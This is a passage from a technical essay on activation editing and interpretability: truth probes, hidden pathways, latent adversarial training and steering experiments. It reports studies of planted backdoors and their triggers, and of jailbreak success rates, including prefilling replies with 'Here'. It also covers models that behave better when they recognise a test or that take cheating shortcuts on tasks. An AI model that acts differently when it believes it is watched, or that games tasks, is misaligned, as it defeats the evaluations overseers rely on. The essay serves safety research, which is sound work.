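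Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the model computes after the edit. A vector is in the behavioural null space for a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the output unchanged. For example, a model might use only the sign of some number. Changing that number from 3 to 7 would then leave the output the same, even if no text produces the resulting combination of values.

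An edit that doesn't harm the model's output can still make truth probes disagree. If the edit adds a vector that the later layers ignore, that vector stays in the residual stream, where the probes read it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmful therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### A unit that text never switches on

A harmful edit needs only one unit with a threshold. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that computes

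a = ReLU(u·h − 3.2)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and u is a fixed direction. On every text, u·h is at most 3, so the unit always outputs 0. Suppose also that the model answers "true" when e − 2a is positive, where e is its evidence for the statement. For a statement with e = 2, the total is 2 and the answer is "true". If an edit pushes u·h to 5 and leaves e alone, the unit outputs 1.8 and the total falls to 2 − 3.6 = −1.6. The answer changes to "false", although the evidence is the same as before.

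Let truth probe A read e and truth probe B read e − 2a. The probes agree on every text because a is always 0 on text, and the edit makes them disagree. This disagreement depends on the model's computation, unlike the splits in the closed-form case, but the model never performs that computation on text.

This unit contributes nothing to the Jacobian at the original activation, because a ReLU has a slope of zero below its threshold. A search finds the unit only if another part of the objective, or a random start, pushes u·h above 3.2.

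In a slightly larger example, Grant and colleagues show that one edit can work in different ways on different inputs. Their small network has three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. Class B inputs produce a sum of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes moves both class B inputs in the example into class A. For one input, the sum comes from a unit that is also active on class A inputs, while for the other it comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would count both as equally successful.

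A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a third possible answer. With a weak context signal, the network gives the expected answer to the edited input. With a somewhat stronger signal, the hidden unit makes the network give the third answer, which it would not have given at that signal strength without the edit. Checking an edit on a few prompts may therefore miss some of its effects.

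### The dispute over real models

Makelov and colleagues argue that hidden pathways are probably common in real language models. They studied activation patching, which means running a model on one text and replacing part of its activation with the corresponding part from another text. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to replace. In its simplest form, it uses gradient descent to find a single direction v along which a swap makes the model answer as it would for the other text.

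Such a direction can combine two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that its value varies between texts but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that its value could affect the output but hardly varies between texts. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

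Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as it would for an input of 5, although the third number in the activation, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John then gives something to someone the model should name as Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP to transfer information about the order of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't affect the output on its own, reduced this to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased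 the preference for the correct name. They also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

They expect the same in any unused MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. The MLP also receives this information, so some direction in its activations will correlate with it, and some other direction can influence the components that read it.

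Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject both the label "illusion" and the evidence that the phenomenon is common. They applied the null-space test to the third number in the toy network, which carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a null-space part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The direction therefore fails the test, even though Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful.

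The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. Both figures assume the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, both directions keep 100% of the effect, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their counterexample, but rescaling removes it. The test can't identify the illusory direction in this network with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

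Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed which name the model rated more likely in only 4.2% of cases. A large relative change in log-odds can be a tiny change in probability. If a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its log-odds fall by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three such changes together would be enough to flip it.

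In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger GPT-2 model complete one fact with the answer to another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This makes the experiment easier to criticise, since many directions could make a model return one fixed answer, as Wu and colleagues note. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

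Nobody disputes that the patch in GPT-2 changes the output. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's latent structure, not an illusion. But a direction can show what the weights can do even if the model doesn't use it when processing text. If truth probes disagree only because of such a direction, they may never disagree on a real statement.

### Planting pathways on purpose

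This dispute is hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows which edits work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways of their own in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

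It uses two tasks. In the grammar task, the model chooses between "are" and "is" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the pronoun task, the model chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention edits one activation to make the model give the answer to a paired prompt, such as one about a queen.

Each planted unit works like the ReLU unit above. Liu and Chen measured the highest value that the unit's input reaches on any benchmark prompt and set the threshold slightly above it, so the unit is silent on all of them. They planted 24 units in each configuration, with four ways of influencing the answer:

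- New units affect the answer directly.
- The units drive one existing neuron (a single number computed inside an MLP).
- The units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- The units drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range.

In the last case, text can produce each value separately but not the combination. For example, an edit might give opposite values to two coordinates that are equal on every text.

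Turning the planted units off shows whether each intervention relied on them. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the units on, it was a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance and clamping

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes start from less natural activations. They measured the distance from each edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour and to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task, these measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for detecting wrong-mechanism successes among all successes. That is worse than chance, so edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the grammar task, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62.

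A likely reason is that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's normal mechanism often takes a larger edit. Limiting how far edited activations can be from natural ones may therefore remove more genuine successes than false ones.

Liu and Chen got better results by examining what the later layers did:

1. On ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run, record the usual range of every later MLP neuron at the last token position.
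2. Repeat the edited run, but move any neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest end of it. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the previous ones.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the chosen answer disappears, and divide by the model's typical preference on ordinary prompts.

In the example with e = 2, the unit's natural range is just 0, so clamping it brings the total back from −1.6 to 2, a shift of 3.6 away from "false". If the typical preference is 2, the score is 3.6 / 2 = 1.8. An edit that affects only the null space of the later layers scores 0, because none of the neurons change.

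This test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 whenever the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. The table gives the results for the pronoun task. The last column is for a version that moves the later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping them.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, neurons out of range | Clamping, neurons out of range | Clamping, neurons in range | Correction and clamping, neurons in range |
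|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores partly reflect the design of the benchmark. Liu and Chen define the correct label by turning the pathway off. When the pathway consists of new silent units, clamping them to zero is almost the same operation, so Liu and Chen treat the pathways with out-of-range neurons as a sanity check.

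The in-range pathways are the harder test, and simple clamping mostly fails on them. On the grammar task, clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 but 0.63 to 0.65 for the other three models. Correcting towards natural activations raised those three scores to between 0.75 and 0.85. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance.

### Optimisers prefer the shortcut

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of the successes when they pushed neurons out of range. Gradient descent found the planted pathways more often than the model's normal mechanism because they changed the answer more easily.

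On the grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In-range pathways accounted for fewer of the successes on both tasks, at most 38%.

In another version, the researchers tried to exclude the genuine signal by barring DAS from the 32 directions in which activations varied most and from the direction it had learned before they planted the pathways. On the pronoun task with out-of-range neurons, the restricted search still changed the answer in 8% to 26% of cases, and 76% to 100% of these changes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

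Adding a penalty to the training objective can steer unrestricted DAS toward the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen penalized the distance between the later MLP activations and those on ordinary prompts with the intended answer. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They did not test the penalty on the larger models.

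The penalty was much less useful for restricted DAS. It reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the remaining ones still relied on the planted pathways. With a penalty, the optimiser can find a genuine mechanism only if one is available.

### Models without planted pathways

Optimisers can exploit planted pathways, but this doesn't establish that ordinary models contain such shortcuts. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted the successes that lost more than a typical preference under clamping. For standard interventions, including unrestricted DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task.

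Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was a possible exception. When only one or four high-variation directions were excluded, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task and 12% to 14% on the pronoun task depended on neurons outside their natural range. All these cases came from edits at the last token. These neurons were also active on ordinary prompts, so the edits pushed their activations too far rather than turning on inactive ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted unit to turn off and the clamping itself may affect later layers.

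In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, restricted DAS with one direction excluded succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The excluded direction probably did not contain all of the genuine signal.

The low rates don't rule out other kinds of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, not attention.

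Attention matters. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares DAS directions with a simpler intervention that copies the whole activation from one text into the same place in another. This copying involves no training, so it shows how much of the difference between the texts the model itself passes on from that place.

A single direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the model's preference for an answer. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the preference by w·Δ, while copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The largest possible value of the latter is

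½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and the best d points halfway between w and Δ. It can be large even when w·Δ is zero, because the rest of the activation would normally cancel the effect. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, copying the whole hidden activation from input 5 to input 1 raises the output by 4, but copying it along the best single direction raises the output by about 8.3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 places in six small unmodified models. At 16,489 of them, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the same layer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

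Most of the effect at those 4,300 places came from changes in what the model attended to. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the later attention patterns as they were before the edit, 75% of the summed effect disappeared. This may explain why the clamping test found so little in unmodified models, because an edit can redirect attention without pushing any MLP neuron out of range.

The excess came largely from the training objective, which normally keeps rewarding DAS for a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of copying the whole activation instead, the excess mostly disappeared. This doesn't settle whether Makelov and colleagues were right to speak of an illusion, but it gives both sides something to measure. We also don't know whether any input could activate the same pathways.

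### Checking a split between truth probes

None of these experiments used truth probes. They concern a model's choice between two words in short grammar, pronoun and similar tasks, whereas a search for splits changes the scores of two classifiers that read an intermediate layer. Applying the results to truth probes is therefore an inference, made mainly because the optimisation problems are alike. A search that maximises the split margin also favours larger effects, whichever route through the model produces them.

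If the inference holds, researchers should not trust a split just because the edited activation is close to natural ones at the edited layer. The diffusion-model correction described earlier has the same limitation, because it makes the edited activation more typical without checking what later layers do with it. Researchers should also examine the layers between the edit and the probes.

The clamping test needs adapting here. Liu and Chen take each neuron's range from ordinary runs with the same answer, but until someone finds a text that makes the probes disagree, there are no ordinary runs with the same pair of answers. One could use the range over all ordinary statements, both true and false, but it is wider, so the test would miss more. If the probes agree again after clamping, the disagreement depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. If they still disagree, the disagreement may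 depend on an unnatural combination of neurons or on redirected attention, or it may be genuine.

Penalizing unnatural later activations could also help the search, but probably not when the probes agree on every text, because there is then no natural route to a disagreement. Much the same problem arose with restricted DAS, where nearly all the successes that remained despite the penalty used planted pathways.

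Clamping can also remove a disagreement that matters. Only the factors of a very large number turn on Jermyn's switch. It stays off on all ordinary text, so clamping would keep it off, just as it would keep off the ReLU unit that no text can activate. The test can show that a disagreement depends on activity outside the usual range, but not whether some rare text would cause the same activity.

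## When does a result at an unreachable state carry over to real text?

If two truth probes agree on every activation in some set, they agree on every text whose activation lies in that set, even if most of the set is unreachable. If they disagree somewhere in the set, the disagreement may involve only activations that no text produces, so it doesn't show that they disagree on any text. Searching activations instead of texts therefore makes agreement more informative and disagreement less informative.

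To carry agreement over from activations to text, we need a set of activations that is sure to include those the texts of interest produce, and a proof that the probes agree throughout that set, but it is hard to get both at once.

### How far apart two scores can get

Let u_A and u_B again be the probes' weight vectors, both of length 1, with cosine similarity c. An edit δ changes the gap between the scores, s_A − s_B, by (u_A − u_B)·δ. If the edit is no longer than ε, the gap changes by at most

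ε‖u_A − u_B‖ = ε√(2 − 2c)

This is 0.45ε for c = 0.9 and 0.14ε for c = 0.99.

Suppose c is 0.9 and both probes give a statement a score of 2. As before, they can't disagree until the activation has moved 2 units, and just beyond that they can disagree only weakly. When they disagree, the gap between their scores is the sum of the two scores' distances from zero. Within 4 units of the statement's activation, the gap is at most 1.8, so the probes can't disagree with both scores 1 or more from zero. This holds for every text whose activation lies within that distance.

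To check whether a particular text falls inside the region, one has to run the model, which already gives the two probe scores. The bound is therefore useful only when a general argument places a whole class of texts inside the region. Normalisation provides one such argument. If the probes read activations straight after a standard normalisation step, every text gives a vector of length at most √d, which is about 54 for the 2,880 numbers in a gpt-oss-120b activation. But at c = 0.9 the gap between the two scores can reach 24 within that distance of zero, even if the probes have no constant terms, so the region that contains every text also contains very decisive splits.

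A region based on how activations vary has a similar problem. If natural activations followed a bell curve, each dimension would add about 1 to the squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A typical activation would then be about 54 standard deviations from the average, or 14 if only 200 dimensions mattered. The decisive split calculated earlier for probes with a correlation of 0.95 was 12.6 standard deviations from the average, so a region large enough to contain ordinary text also contains this split. Text practically never produces the split, because that would take one large deviation in a particular direction instead of the many small deviations that make up a typical text's distance.

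If the search edits an earlier layer, the bound must also account for how much the layers in between can stretch the edit. If they stretch it by a factor of at most K, the gap at the probes' layer changes by at most Kε√(2 − 2c). The Jacobian measures the stretching only around one activation, so K needs a separate argument that covers the whole region. A gradient search that finds no split can't replace that argument, because it may have stopped at a local optimum.

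### Training on states that no text produces

Latent adversarial training relies on the same one-way inference, but uses it to change a model instead of to diagnose one. The version that Casper and colleagues tested has the objective

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for the layers before the edit and g_θ for the layers after it. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the desired output yᵢ for the input xᵢ. The maximum is the inner loop described earlier, and the minimum is the outer loop.

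If rewording a prompt moves its activation by less than ε, the maximum covers the reworded prompt, so its loss can't be higher than the maximum. Training that lowers the maximum therefore lowers the upper bound on the loss for every such rewording, whether or not any text produces the worst edit. In optimisation theory, the activation search is a relaxation of the search over inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this relaxation is what allows the method to cover failures that developers haven't found.

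Training on edits also makes the loss less sensitive to activations in general. For small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

L + ε‖∇L‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Training therefore pushes down the length of this gradient as well as the loss. If the length falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of wording that moves the activation by 2 units can raise the loss by only about 0.2 instead of 1.

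Neither argument is a guarantee in practice, because the inner search may miss the worst edit and a real attack may move the activation much farther than ε. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the training helps on text.

### Results on attacks absent from training

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, such as a rare keyword. They then trained the models further on clean data with no triggers, using either optimised edits to a hidden layer, random edits of the same size, or adversarial changes to the input.

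The clearest success came from an image classifier. The researchers plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack and compared the areas under the curves. Hidden-layer edits improved this area by 68% more than pixel changes did, both for 18 kinds of attack not seen in training and for backdoors triggered by a pasted patch. For backdoors triggered by natural objects, the advantage was only 1.5%.

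On text the advantage was much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the corresponding figures were 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for backdoors. The researchers planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat twice, with a different clean dataset each time. Hidden-layer edits removed the backdoors better with one dataset and worse with the other. Under some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened a backdoor. The text experiments also don't compare unreachable states with reachable ones, because their "input" changes were edits to the embedding layer, which need not match any words.

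Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, using embedding-layer edits together with their version, in which the inner search aims for a particular harmful reply. They then attacked the model with text. The table compares it with a model that had only ordinary refusal training.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Success after refusal training | Success with edits added |
|---|---|---|
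| Another model rewrites the request | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the reply | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus token swaps | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Performance on a standard knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the deeper layers, since the embedding edits may account for part of it.

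Sheshadri and colleagues compared training Llama 2 on edited activations with training it on real token strings found by a gradient-guided search. This is the closest available comparison of activation search and input search as sources of training examples. The model trained on edited activations did as well or better on all but one measure, with less than a seven-hundredth of the passes through the network. Activation search seems to have been the better method for this purpose, even though no text produces its examples.

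Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. They compared preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones, with and without hidden-layer edits. A separate reward model scored each model's replies when the trigger was present, giving safer replies higher scores.

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With hidden-layer edits |
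|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

For the fifth model, they also trained on guesses at the trigger. The score was −12.74 without the edits and 2.43 with them.

These results resemble what Jermyn hoped for, a switch that can be reached without the text that turns it on. Plausibly, the edits and the trigger act on some of the same later computation, so training against one also weakens the other. But the model may instead have become more reluctant in general. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the training removes the responsible circuitry.

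Some findings suggest that the removal was incomplete. A harmful request presented as a question about twentieth-century history still got past the Llama 3 model. In experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge, repeated retraining on just two examples recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for models trained without the edits. A model can be robust to prompts or to activation edits without being robust to both, so each has to be tested separately.

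### Edits as a substitute for rewording

A search for disagreements between truth probes would ideally change a statement's wording without changing its meaning. *Same Question, Different Words* tries to do this by editing activations. The paper first examined 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase with the worst reply tended to have an activation unusually far from the original question's, but the correlation between this distance and the drop in reply quality was only 0.36.

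The training method therefore looks for the longest edit that leaves the loss on a good reply nearly unchanged:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |L(with δ) − L(without δ)| ≤ τ

where τ is a small limit. This restriction is supposed to preserve the meaning, but it doesn't ensure that the edit resembles any paraphrase. A vector that later layers ignore also satisfies it, at any length. The edits did keep growing throughout the inner search, however tight the limit was. This is what one would expect if the search was using such vectors, although there may be other reasons.

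Training with edits helped only slightly on real paraphrases. A judge model compared the replies with GPT-4's. On the worst paraphrase of each question, Llama 3 8B's win rate was 1.4% after ordinary training, 2.0% after training with edits, and 3.1% after training for consistent replies to 10,000 pairs of real paraphrases. On Mistral 7B, the win rate was 1.59% with edits and 1.64% with the better of two methods that used real paraphrases. The edits did better on the average paraphrase in both models. With 100 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to think that edits can replace real paraphrases in the worst case.

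Training can tolerate many edits that don't resemble the effect of any text. Teaching a model to withstand an unreachable state wastes some effort and perhaps slightly worsens ordinary performance, but a researcher who treats that state as a finding about text may draw a false conclusion. Success on unseen attacks is evidence that some of the edits have something in common with real prompts, but it doesn't identify which ones.

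### Steering along truth directions

Researchers can also push activations along a truth direction and see whether the model's answers become more accurate. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find such directions and shifts the activations while the model writes. The method makes answers more truthful, even though the shifted activations are almost surely unreachable for the reasons Mishra and colleagues proved.

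Ying and colleagues found that the probe that detected truth best did not provide the best steering vector. To obtain general truth directions, they trained a probe on all their kinds of data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions each classified statements well across all the domains. They then removed the shared directions and trained probes on one domain at a time. The resulting directions worked well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

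They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, so the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, so the ratio fell by about 7%.

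The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, reaching about +0.10 and −0.11 in the most confident tenth of cases. When the model initially favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct answer unchanged. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but didn't reliably flip its answers.

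### Does the better steering direction show what the model uses?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. A short calculation shows how a mixture could make answers worse. For small edits, the effects of perpendicular directions add up. Suppose that steering along a factual direction has an effect of +0.05 and steering the same distance along a sycophancy direction has an effect of −0.15. Steering that distance halfway between them then has an effect of

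(0.05 − 0.15)/√2 = −0.07

A probe along the halfway direction could still detect both factual errors and sycophantic lies. The −0.15 is invented, but in the experiment the sycophancy direction did reduce accuracy more than the general direction.

If this explanation is right, the ranking depends partly on the test. The questions were all about facts, which favours directions trained on facts. The general direction might do better on questions where the model is likely to flatter the user.

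A probe can be accurate even if the direction it reads has no influence on the model's output. In the earlier example of a model that writes the same number into two coordinates, suppose that the later layers use only the first. Steering the first coordinate then changes the model's answer, while steering the second has no effect. Probes on the two coordinates still agree on every text, so steering shows which coordinate the later layers use without revealing a text on which the probes differ.

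An effect is harder to interpret than the absence of one, because it may come from a hidden pathway and because vectors for quite different concepts can have the same effect. For example, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b with vectors for sycophancy and with vectors for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of the model. Both sets of vectors raised the model's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognise that it is being tested, by similar amounts. Someone who had tried only the scheming vectors might have concluded that the awareness was a sign of scheming.

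When steering has no effect, the most likely explanation is that the model doesn't use that direction at that layer for that task. But another copy of the same information could be keeping the answer unchanged.

### Steering a model's sense of being tested

AI companies have to work out whether results carry over to real text when they test models that can recognise tests. A model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, so some companies suppress that recognition inside the model and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

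Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes such an experiment on an early version of the model. Anthropic built three steering vectors, each the difference between activations on prompts that describe a situation and on similar prompts that don't. The three situations were an agent recognising that it is in a test, someone monitoring an agent's outputs, and an agent behaving differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting at which odd or broken replies remained negligible.

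Steering could change a model's behaviour whatever the vector represents, so Anthropic also made control vectors from harmless pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". An automated system then tested the model in a range of scenarios and scored its replies for misaligned behaviour.

Suppressing the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less often overall than two earlier Claude models did without steering. Anthropic concluded that suppressing the awareness modestly increases certain kinds of misbehaviour, as it had in previous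 models.

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary vector of this size would have had the same effect, but they can't show that the effect came from the model no longer recognising a test. Prompts about tests and monitoring may also differ from their counterparts in how suspicious the situation seems. A vector that reduces suspicion would make a model more willing to help with misuse, even if the model's sense of being tested played no part. In that case, the experiment would overstate how much worse the model behaves in real use.

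It could also understate the difference, because the vectors may suppress the awareness only partly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares steering vectors with prompts on a model whose replies contain a particular marker more often when the prompt suggests a test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Stating that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Steering vectors had less effect than prompts.

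Anthropic's experiment therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. The one-way inference would give an upper limit if misbehaviour stayed low under every edit in a region known to contain the model's states in real use. The experiment tested only three directions at one strength, which don't cover such a region. It does give researchers a reason to look for ordinary prompts that have the same effect, especially prompts that invite misuse.

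In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour. Later models recognise tests more often. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that the card does little to estimate how much, or in which direction, the recognition changes the model's behaviour.

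Changing the prompt can test this while keeping the activations reachable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 only dropped from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The added line also makes the model more aware of the test, whereas Anthropic's steering made it less aware, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. But the 27-point drop was measured on real text, so no further argument is needed to carry it over to that prompt. It remains uncertain whether the model behaves the same way when it works out for itself that it is in a test.

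## Can an unreachable state show what a model believes?

If two truth probes disagree at an unreachable activation, they are different functions. Together with other tests, the disagreement can also help show which feature the model uses. It can't show how the model would respond to any text, and its relevance to what the model believes depends on what a belief is.

### Four claims

Suppose a search edits a statement's activation until probe A returns "true" and probe B returns "false". The weakest conclusion is that A and B are different functions. The edited activation proves this even if no text produces it, but the probes' weights already show it.

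A researcher might also conclude that the later layers use the feature A reads but not the one B reads. Supporting this requires changing each feature separately and comparing the effects on the model's output. The edited activations can be unreachable, because the claim is about how later layers respond to a change. But the researcher also has to rule out hidden pathways, since the optimised edits in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* worked through them when they were available.

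Predicting how the model will answer a particular question requires running the question or having a proof that covers it, and an unreachable activation provides neither. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a text attack on 572 harmful requests. Making the reply begin with the word "Here" got six ordinary chat models to comply with 77% to 100% of the requests. On a Llama 3 8B model with latent adversarial training, this never worked, but steering worked 91% of the time. Someone who had seen only the steering result might have wrongly expected the text attack to work too.

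The claim that the model believes the statement is the hardest to support, because one first has to decide what counts as a belief.

### Why an accurate probe may not have found a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier kind of truth probe on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Last-layer probes trained on statements about subjects such as animals and cities correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements, but only 40.8% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on these negated statements to 52.6%, still close to chance.

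They doubt that more training data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can reliably label only uncontroversial statements, and for these, truth coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community".

Even a probe that is right about every statement may not be measuring the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly. A probe could similarly extract accurate information that the model itself doesn't use. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must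 use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

Models may still have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

The same two philosophers proposed a fuller set of standards a year later. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four requirements:

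- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about statements that the model should be in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Of the four requirements, activation search can directly help test only use. The other three concern answers to statements, and a vector that no text produces doesn't correspond to any statement.

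In one illustration of use, Herrmann and Levinstein describe a researcher who takes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushes it towards "false", and asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. However, a belief affects behaviour only in combination with goals. True beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform the user and one whose goal is to deceive the user, but the two models will give different answers.

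### Dispositions and causal roles

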